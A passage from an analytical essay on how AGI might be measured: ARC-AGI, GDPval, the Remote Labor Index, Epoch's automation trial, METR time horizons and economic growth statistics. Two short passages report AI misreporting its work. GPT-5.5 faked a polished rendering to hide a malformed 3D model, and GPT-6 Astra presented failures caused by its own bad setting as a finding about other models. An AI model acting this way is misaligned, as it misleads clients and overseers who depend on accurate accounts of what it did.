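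The test also counts only the experience that a system gains during the game. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it, and Astra had a vast amount of training before its first move. A model trained on thousands of similar games would probably need fewer actions in a new one, but that skill would come from the training rather than from an ability to learn efficiently, which is the problem Chollet warned about. The action counts can't show whether this happened. But Astra's notes suggest that it was learning as it played. It recorded, in its own shorthand, where the objects were, what each control did and which moves had to come next, and these details differed from game to game. The safest conclusion is that Astra learns short new games more efficiently than most people do, given its prior knowledge, which nobody has measured.

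The phrase "as efficiently as a human can" also doesn't specify which resource to count. Chollet chose information but listed computing, time and energy as reasonable alternatives. Astra is still behind humans on cost, at least, since the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while a participant earned less than $18 for completing one.

Small systems can also score well. In ARC Prize's 2026 competition, where entries run offline on a single graphics processor for up to nine hours, the winning team scored 72.56% on the private ARC-AGI-3 games. If a specialised program can do this, a high score is weak evidence of broad ability.

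ARC-AGI is therefore more useful for ruling AGI out than for confirming it. A system that fails at a game ordinary people can learn in ten minutes doesn't meet ARC Prize's definition. If it succeeds, there is one less reason to doubt that it is AGI, and the designers look for another. This could go on until nobody can think of a test that ordinary people pass and AI fails. ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027, may depart from that approach. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas, which many ordinary people might also fail.

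### Two tests of discovery

Demis Hassabis's Einstein Test requires invention, because a system must derive general relativity from what people knew in 1911, four years before Einstein completed the theory. The cut-off date addresses Chollet's argument by limiting how much developers can improve a system's performance through training data.

To run the test, a developer would train a new model from scratch on books, papers and measurements from before 1912, then ask it to reconcile gravity with special relativity. Examiners could check the resulting theory against known numbers. Astronomers in 1911 already knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity explains the difference. General relativity also predicts that the Sun bends passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds. The second number is a particularly good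 check because Einstein published a prediction of about half that size in 1911, and a model that only elaborated on published ideas would probably predict the smaller number.

Later knowledge in the training data is the most obvious thing that could spoil the test. A scan of an 1890 textbook may include an introduction from 1950, and library catalogues sometimes have the wrong date. Developers also usually refine a model with feedback from people who know about general relativity, or from other models trained on text about it. Even the question is a hint, because it singles out one of the many puzzles of 1911 and implies that it has a solution. Examiners could look for leaks by asking the model about later events, such as the First World War. They could also fix the question and the number of attempts in advance, so that nobody could keep rewording the prompt until the model succeeded.

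A failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1912 than modern models train on, so the model might have had too little to learn from. A single theory is also a very small sample, so examiners could repeat the test with other dates and discoveries, such as quantum mechanics from what physicists knew in 1924.

The AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett proposed in 2025 that intelligence is the ability to adapt and that an AGI would be an "artificial scientist". One way to test whether an AI system meets this definition would be to give it and several human research groups the same budget, equipment and time, let them choose their own questions within a field, and ask other laboratories to replicate their findings. Nobody would know the answers in advance, so they couldn't leak into the training data, although reviewers would still have to check that a "discovery"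 hadn't already been published in an obscure journal. Luck could decide the outcome of a single project, so the comparison would need many projects.

Human help is harder to exclude. If people choose the question, discard failed attempts or spot which result matters, part of the discovery is theirs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It was a discovery by any standard, but Bernhard Riemann had posed the problem in 1859, and checking a proof doesn't require a laboratory. Faisal reports ARC Prize's view that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. An artificial scientist would also have to find the problems, and other scientists can need years to judge whether a new question was worth asking.

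## Can samples of paid work show that the threshold has been crossed?

The Charter definition is about work, so the most direct way to check it is to give AI systems paid work and compare their results with those of professionals. Nobody can do this for the whole economy, but a sample might be enough, just as a pollster can interview a thousand people to estimate how a country will vote. So far, results have differed widely between samples. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 beat professionals in 39% of comparisons on one set of tasks, GDPval, but did at least as well as them on only 1.7% of the projects in another, the Remote Labor Index.

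### GDPval

To choose tasks for *GDPval*, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). In each sector, it selected the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings (four in retail trade), 44 in all. To decide which occupations were mostly digital, it had an AI model label every task listed for them in O*NET, the US government's database of jobs, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance, frequency and relevance. The final list includes lawyers, software developers, registered nurses and concierges.

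Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total, based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a professional's finished work. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn instructions and screenshots into an illustrated manual for handling reservations. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

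The main results come from a "gold" subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison takes over an hour. Graders could sometimes guess the source, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The main measure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader thinks the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

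At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best rate, 47.6%. Patwardhan and colleagues reported a rate of roughly 74% for the top model in a poster, also titled *GDPval* (2026), at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

Parity with experts is a little above the 50% that the poster uses, because the rate counts ties as well as wins. If an AI's work were as good as a second professional's, and graders called a tie in 10% of comparisons, the AI would win 45% and tie 10%, for a rate of 55%. Ties also don't show that an AI outperforms anyone, which the Charter definition requires, so it helps that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the win rate separately from wins plus ties.

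A high win rate also doesn't show that a system can work without supervision. GPT-5 finished its tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals, who took 404 minutes on average. But it took an expert 109 minutes to review a deliverable, and if the work wasn't good enough, the expert would have to do the task anyway. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out the expected time when an expert tries the model once and then takes over if necessary:

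4.5 minutes for GPT-5 + 109 for review + 61% × 404 for redoing the failures ≈ 360 minutes

This is only 1.12 times faster than doing the task without AI. Even if every deliverable were good enough, the time spent on review would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times. Most of the potential saving depends on whether the work still needs such careful review, which the win rate doesn't measure.

### What a perfect score would cover

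People in the 44 occupations in GDPval earn about $3 trillion a year. That is between 25% and 30% of all US wages, which total roughly $10–12 trillion depending on what the statistics include. An AI that won every comparison would therefore show, at best, that it outperforms people at 30% of American work, measured by wages. It might also be better at much of the remaining 70%, but showing that would require other evidence.

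Even 30% is an overestimate, because an occupation counts towards the $3 trillion in full even if up to 40% of its tasks are not digital. A nurse's written report could be a GDPval task, for instance, but lifting a patient could not. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out work that involves a lot of tacit knowledge, confidential personal information, proprietary software or communication with other people. The gold subset covers 208 of the 1,470 occupational tasks they count in O*NET, or about 14%.

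*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP, because AI's effects are very uneven and many tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Its benchmark skips government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. This is a sensible way to compare the most advanced models, but it would be a poor test of a claim about most work, because excellent results in chip design are weak evidence that a system could replace an estate agent.

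### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from projects that people had already completed. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After adding some projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240. Each includes a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633.

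One of the briefs asks for a new version of a client's engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. The freelancer had to deliver a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. For each project, three graders compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional.

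When the index launched in October 2025, the best system was an agent called Manus, with an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Those six were cheaper than average, so Manus earned only 1.2% of the $143,991 that all the projects had cost. Many failures were basic, such as corrupted files or videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had completed about 16% of the freelance projects in the test. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%, while Clark gives 16.1% in *Import AI 464*. The figures differ because only 218 of the 240 projects could be graded before the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A rate of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 successes, which would be 14.6% of all 240 if Fable 5 had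 failed the other 22. The 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes out of 240, so graders apparently finished the missing projects later and accepted three of them.

The highest score on Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) was 15.8% in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so the best current system would probably score higher.

Part of the rise from 2.5% came from better test conditions rather than better models. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 per project. In July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more. Agents could also work on each project for up to 24 hours, using a computer with over 30 professional applications, while a second AI agent criticised the work and sent it back for revision. These conditions make the new figure a better estimate of what AI can do.

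### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5 took both tests in 2025, so the gap between its scores can't be due to progress in AI.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks written by professionals in 44 occupations | Past projects, mostly from freelancers |
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Common files | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, design files |
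| What graders decide | Which deliverable is better | Whether a client would accept the AI's work in place of the professional's |
| GPT-5's result | 39% wins | 1.7% wins or ties |

The kind of work is probably the largest factor. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. They deliberately included much more design, architecture, animation and audio in RLI. At launch, the successful RLI projects included report writing and data visualisation, which would have fitted easily into GDPval, as well as sound editing and simple images such as logos. AI did much worse when it had to operate specialised software and check how the result looked. For example, when a client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model and used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of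 the room.

RLI also requires whole projects. If a client ordered a floor plan, several furniture layouts and a set of realistic pictures, a good floor plan doesn't make up for an unusable picture. Requiring complete work can lower scores a lot. Clark reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% with credit for partly completed tasks, but only 20.6% when it had to complete the whole task.

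Task length doesn't consistently predict how well models do. On GDPval, win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. But on RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall as projects took people longer, and may have risen slightly. The models still couldn't do some jobs that a skilled person can do quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some long projects in minutes.

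The two tests also differ less in context than they seem to. GDPval's prompts contain everything a worker needs to know, and graders rated 89% of the gold tasks as well specified. The RLI briefs also include enough information to complete the project. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, often because it couldn't work out what to use. Missing context is therefore a better explanation of why AI might disappoint in an ordinary office than of why it scored so differently on these two tests.

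GDPval's results suggest that acceptability is a less strict standard than preference. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to look at the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the professional's work. The experts rated about 29% of these as bad or catastrophic and thought another 23% were better than the professional's work, which leaves about 48% that were usable but not as good. Since GPT-5 lost no more than 61% of its comparisons, at most about 18% of its work was unfit for use. If graders had asked only whether each deliverable was acceptable, GPT-5 might have scored over 80%.

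RLI graders had to judge together whether work was as good as the professional's and whether a client would accept it. Their scale has one rating for work that is worse than the professional's and that a client would reject, and two for work that is at least as good and that a client would accept. It has no rating for work that is a bit worse but still acceptable, which was the most common verdict on GPT-5's losing work in GDPval. How graders handle these cases could change the automation rate a lot. To test this, RLI graders could judge GDPval deliverables by RLI's rules, and GDPval graders could judge RLI deliverables by GDPval's rules.

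Graders can also prefer work for its appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 came first at GDPval's launch largely because of its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. A client might reasonably prefer the more attractive report and only later discover an expensive error in it.

### Epoch's test of its own work

A company that wants to automate a job needs the work to be as good as what it expects from its own employees, which is a more specific standard than either test uses. Epoch AI applied this standard to tasks its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and writing short articles. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the October round used six models and 11 tasks. Staff wrote a rubric for each task, and a score of 100% means they would be happy to hand the task over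 to AI.

In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65% each. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why this doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the work. The models' work on every task would have needed revision, and their points may have come from the easier parts. In one pilot experiment, Astra set an output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who trusted the report would have been worse off than one who never asked for it, even if the report met most of the rubric items.

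Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models tested in November met Epoch's employee standard on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks, so even the best benchmark results didn't mean that a model could meet this standard.

AI passed none of the tasks partly because of how Epoch chose them. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the designers remove each task that AI masters, AI will always fail everything left. Removing those tasks is reasonable for a group that wants to know what its staff still have to do, but a test of whether AI has crossed a threshold has to keep the tasks AI can already do.

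### Time horizons

METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that models can complete at a given reliability, also come from a sample of work. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers gave models over a hundred software tasks of different lengths and fitted a curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here P(t) is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The AI may finish in much less time than t.

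The estimated horizon depends heavily on the reliability required. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply that b is about 0.8, so we can use the curve to estimate the horizon at higher reliability levels.

| Reliability | GPT-5's time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
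| 80% | 25 minutes | METR |
| 95% | About 4 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | Extrapolation |

The extrapolations are very rough, because a few faulty tasks could change them greatly and the curve doesn't fit short tasks well. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that longer tasks get steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Even so, an employer who needs 99% reliability can hand over only much shorter tasks than the headline figure suggests.

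More recent models have much longer horizons, but the estimates are less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At 80% reliability, the Mythos preview's horizon in May was about three hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that models had solved nearly all of the tasks, that few tasks were very long, and that the human completion times for some of those were guesses. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

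The human times add more uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that if these times were consistently off by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would be 2.3 times longer or shorter. But the rate at which the horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence that AI is improving quickly than that it can complete tasks of any particular length.

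Neither 50% nor 80% is an obvious standard for AGI, because people fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing a model's reliability with people's on the same tasks. This is closer to what "outperform" means. If experts complete only 60% of a set of week-long tasks, an AI that completes 70% outperforms them, even though its 80% horizon is less than a week. But METR's participants had little incentive to finish long tasks, so the available data may understate how reliable people are at work.

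Time horizons also don't apply to all work. The Center for AI Safety concluded that it couldn't calculate a meaningful horizon for RLI, because success didn't fall with project length. An AI with a one-month horizon in software might be unable to do a one-hour job in music or animation.

### What a sample could show

If the projects were a random sample of some kind of work, 240 would be enough to test a claim about "most" of it. At a success rate of 60%, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, so we could be confident that the true rate was over half. But nobody has drawn a random sample of the economy. Freelancers chose which of their projects to sell, and the final RLI set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. GDPval's experts chose which parts of their work to turn into tasks. Collecting more tasks in the same way would not correct for this selection.

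A better sample would start with the records of randomly chosen employers and take work from random days, including the dull or confidential parts. Privacy concerns would make this hard to arrange, but it would at least let testers weight each piece of work by hours or wages and report what proportion they could not include.

The graders also have to agree. In GDPval, two human graders agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement. Choosing a winner by tossing a coin would give 50%. The figure for RLI was 94.4%, but two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. Agreement will be more informative once AI succeeds about half the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex.

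Replacing human graders with AI would make testing much cheaper. GDPval's launch results used nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks. Each comparison took over an hour, so grading one model took about a year of full-time work. But AI graders have scored new models too high. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI grader until it matched the human results for older systems, then tried it on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. It gave them 17.9% and 18.8%, while human graders gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, which is enough to see which model is ahead but not to decide whether any model has crossed a threshold.

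Contamination is a greater risk for GDPval, because OpenAI published the prompts and files for all 220 gold tasks, along with an automated grader that developers could train against. The other 1,100 tasks could serve as a check. If a model did much better on the public tasks than on equally difficult private ones, training on the public set would be a likely explanation. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their projects private. The leaderboard scores are all multiples of 1/240, so they seem to include the ten public projects too, but these could add at most about four percentage points to a score.

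Rare failures are hard to measure with a small sample. About 3% of the ratings for GPT-5's losing deliverables in GDPval were "catastrophic", for failures such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. That is up to 1.8% of all its deliverables, or up to four or five a year for a worker who produces one each working day. The experts didn't rate the professionals' work this way, so we don't know how often people make mistakes this bad. If a newer model made none in 220 tasks, its true rate could still be as high as 1.4%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 tasks without a catastrophic failure. They would also need enough time to notice one, and RLI graders spend an average of 11 minutes on each project.

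### From tasks to jobs

An AI could do well on all of these tests and still be unable to do most jobs. GDPval leaves out communication between people, and RLI leaves out projects that involve working with a client or on a team, though these are a large part of many jobs. An accountant may spend the morning finding out why a client's figures don't add up, and only then have a task as clear as the ones in GDPval. Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs.

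Mazeika and colleagues give the best argument that tests of tasks can still show something about jobs. Calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. They argue that an AI able to automate all current remote work, without having been trained narrowly for the test, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs. This is plausible if the score is close to 100% and the tasks are varied. It is much less convincing at 60%, because the missing 40% might include a skill that almost every job requires, such as noticing one's own mistakes.

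Some newer tests try to simulate more of a job. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents must complete a nine-hour workday without constant direction while handling changing responsibilities and company rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. Fable's result is impressive for this kind of test, but an employee who failed on about three days in ten would probably lose the job.

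A simulated day still can't show whether an AI would remember a promise it made to a customer in March or get better at the job by June. The most convincing test would be a trial in real jobs. Researchers could choose positions at random from those that employers were about to fill, assign some to AI systems and others to newly hired people, and give both the same training and supervision. After six months, managers could assess the results without knowing which workers were AI systems, at least in jobs where everyone works remotely. The trial would have to include many different occupations to support a claim about most work, and employers would have to accept the risk of some expensive failures.

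## Would economic statistics reveal AGI?

A trial in real jobs would be slow and expensive, but employers already make a rough comparison whenever they choose between paying for AI and paying people. If AI could do most work better than people, those choices should eventually show up in output and employment figures.

There is a good case for judging AI by economic statistics. Developers can't train a model on a country's GDP the way they can train it on tasks that resemble a benchmark. Buyers are spending their own money, so they tend to stop paying for work that turns out to be useless. National statistics also cover what GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out, such as physical work and teamwork. Unlike the $100 billion profit test, economic growth doesn't depend on one company's accounts.

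### Growth of 10%, or another industrial revolution

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed a growth test in a 2025 interview (Patel, *Satya Nadella*). He dismissed companies' announcements of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%". This was more a suggestion to ignore the term and watch the economy than a definition of AGI.

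The threshold is also less definite than it sounds. Moments earlier, Nadella had said "10%, 7%, developed world, inflation-adjusted, growing at 5%", which mixes three numbers and two groups of countries. The choice of number matters a lot, because after 20 years an economy is 6.7 times as large if it grows at 10% a year and 2.7 times as large if it grows at 5%.

"Transformative AI" is a more ambitious test. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, explains that most readers imagined something much too small, such as the "4th industrial revolution" of business conferences. Muehlhauser charted six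 measures of human well-being and power, and on these the original industrial revolution was a far larger change than the Black Death or the two world wars.

Karnofsky thought this wording left too much to judgement and added a second definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that people later credit with driving such a transition.
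- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or over half of world wages, in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

The item about jobs and wages tests ability, with a fixed base year, and an AI could pass it before any employer had used the AI. The item about surveillance and weapons tests effects, and a narrow system could pass it. Karnofsky intended this, because a narrow system that changed the world would matter as much as a general one. Transformative AI and AGI are therefore different, and evidence of one isn't automatically evidence of the other. Todd likes the term "transformative AI" because it picks out what matters most about AI, but points out that people would only find out afterwards which systems were transformative.

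### Ability and use

A qualified pilot can fly a plane even if no airline has offered them a job. In the same way, an AI might be able to do most work while people use it for very little. At least six things can keep use behind ability:

- Cost: GPT-6 Astra could win ARC-AGI-3's games, but at many times what the human players were paid.
- Regulation: the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in 2026.
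- Liability: in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discounted fare.
- Integration: Nadella recalls that before email and spreadsheets, multinational companies prepared forecasts by passing around faxes and memos. Software couldn't save much of that time until the companies changed the whole process.
- Trust: in GDPval, experts spent far longer checking GPT-5's work than the model spent producing it.
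- Physical bottlenecks: Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers. The US labour force alone was 165 million.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that earlier technological revolutions appeared in economic data years or decades later, after businesses had reorganised around them. Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, and electricity took about 50 years to transform factories and cities.

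AI might spread faster than electricity did, at least in some industries. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical limits would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because its companies are already trying to automate their own work. Cotra also sees an advantage in making the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population depend on use, since people who disagree about how fast AI will spread really disagree about the future. That is a good reason to track use, but it doesn't justify inferring from low use that AI lacks the ability.

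### How AI could do most tasks without 10% growth

Even if firms adopted AI immediately, it could do most tasks and still leave growth below 10%. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks with one worker on each, and every unit of output requires all 100 in fixed proportion, as every car requires one engine and four wheels. AI then learns to do 60 of the tasks at no cost and in any quantity. The 60 displaced workers move to the other 40 tasks, so each of those now has 2.5 workers. Output can't grow any faster than the tasks that still need people:

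Maximum output = 100 / 40 = 2.5 times the old level

Growth over 20 years = 2.5^(1/20) − 1 ≈ 4.7% a year

This AI does "most" tasks by a simple count, yet growth stays below half of Nadella's 10%. If productivity also rose by 2% a year across all tasks for other reasons, growth would be 6.8%. That would be above Nadella's 5% test, just below the 7% one and well below 10%.

The extra growth is also temporary. Once the workers have moved, growth returns to its earlier rate, although the AI is still doing 60% of the tasks. Economists call a one-time rise in output like this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which lasts. If the same rise took less than about nine and a half years, growth would average over 10% until it was complete, so two countries with identical AI could get opposite verdicts because one adopted it faster.

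For the extra growth to average 10% over 20 years, AI would have to do at least 85% of the tasks. A growth test is therefore more likely to detect an AI that can do nearly everything than one that barely meets the Charter definition.

The calculation assumes that AI's work is free and unlimited, that displaced workers do the remaining tasks as well as the people already doing them, and that nothing else, such as land or electricity, runs short. Relaxing any of these assumptions would lower the 2.5. If the displaced workers couldn't do the remaining tasks at all, output wouldn't rise. The calculation also assumes that AI never learns a 61st task, which would raise the limit, and that statisticians measure output correctly, which they might not. If AI gave people many more years of healthy life, for example, GDP would include only part of the benefit.

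### If tasks can replace one another

Fixed proportions are an extreme case. A shop with an excellent website needs fewer sales assistants, so plenty of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. A value of 0 means fixed proportions, and higher values mean that tasks can replace one another more easily. If people still do a fraction f of the tasks and σ is below 1, the formula that Erdil and Besiroglu derive can be written as:

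Maximum output = (1 / f)^(1 / (1 − σ)) times the old level

With f at 0.4, as in the example, this gives:

| Elasticity (σ) | Maximum output | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 times | 4.7% a year |
| 0.2 | 3.1 times | 5.9% a year |
| 0.5 | 6.3 times | 9.6% a year |
| 0.7 | 21 times | 16.5% a year |

At a σ of 1 or more, nothing in the formula limits output. Whether the same AI passes the growth test would therefore depend on the value of σ, which economists don't agree on. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the American economy, but these are for replacing workers with machines in general and may be a poor guide to replacing one task with another. They also warn that treating AI's work as unlimited exaggerates the largest results.

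The Stanford economist Charles Jones is at the other end, using 0.2. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The result depends mostly on the assumption about whether people can change jobs. With these numbers, the model behind the table also gives 19% if none of the displaced labour moves to the remaining tasks, but output would be 2.4 times as large if all of it moved.

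New tasks can either slow growth or speed it up. If the AI economy also needs ten new tasks that only people can do, such as checking AI's work, the 100 workers are spread across 50 tasks, so output only doubles and growth over 20 years falls to 3.5% a year. But if the new tasks go into products that people can buy instead of the old ones, they don't limit production of the old ones, and total output can rise further. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) avoid the problem by keeping the list of tasks fixed and letting people invent new ways to do them. For instance, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

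Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They fitted their model to American data since 1950 and projected that faster automation would make output only 4% higher by 2040 than otherwise. Growth eventually reaches at least 5% a year in all their scenarios, but it takes decades. They describe the numbers as very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry's work was already automated.

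Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about growth to these weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Jones extrapolates from a century in which people automated about 2% of the remaining tasks each year, and that a sufficiently general AI could break the pattern. This seems right, because past machines were so narrow that engineers had to automate each weak link separately, while an AI that could learn any job might remove the last ones quickly. But Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that growth could accelerate once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. An AI that does 60% of tasks would not meet that condition. The dispute is mostly about how soon machines will meet it.

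### Growth and job losses without AGI

Economic statistics can also suggest AGI when there isn't any, because a long series of narrow machines can transform an economy. One combine harvester does the work of dozens of farm labourers, and software replaced most typists and travel agents, but none of these machines could do anything else. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, there would have been essentially no growth in American productivity from then until 2023.

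Growth of 10% isn't proof of AGI either. China's economy grew by roughly that much each year for three decades after 1978, largely by adopting technology and methods that richer countries already had. Nadella's version of the test is less prone to this error because it uses growth for the whole world, which has no richer economy to copy from.

Spending on AI can raise GDP before AI does any useful work. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment connected to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend. Builders would have earned the same wages even if the models in those data centres had turned out to be useless.

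Very useful technologies can also leave the growth rate unchanged. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet. An ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet there has been no visible change in the growth rate. These inventions may have kept growth at 2%, but that is hard to check without knowing what would have happened without them.

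### The labour market in late 2026

The unemployment rate can fall while employers are cutting jobs, so a low rate is weak evidence against the arrival of machines that outperform people at most work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. People without jobs count as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so the rate can fall when they give up looking.

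Economists disagreed about whether this was good news. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because, he argued, employers were running out of people to hire. Low unemployment means that AI has not yet left a large share of willing workers without jobs, but it is weak evidence about what AI can do. In the example with 100 tasks, AI takes over 60 and unemployment never rises, because everyone moves to the other 40.

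Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, or one American worker in 800 over three and a half years. The count doesn't include jobs that firms stopped filling. Using a model meant to include them, Goldman estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month.

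The count also relies on the reasons employers give. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, found that employers blamed AI for 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. That 97% drop doesn't reflect a similar decline in AI's abilities. Some of it may be real, because firms cut jobs in bursts, but their incentives to blame AI may also have changed. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is automating than that it hired too many people, while customers and politicians may prefer the opposite.

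Even an honest answer can mislead. Andy Challenger, of the same firm, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles" was disappearing. A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for data centres could truthfully blame AI, even though no AI does their work.

Layoffs may also come long after companies become able to automate the work. Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, the next recession could bring a sudden wave of AI layoffs without any recent advance in AI.

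### Who is the comparison group?

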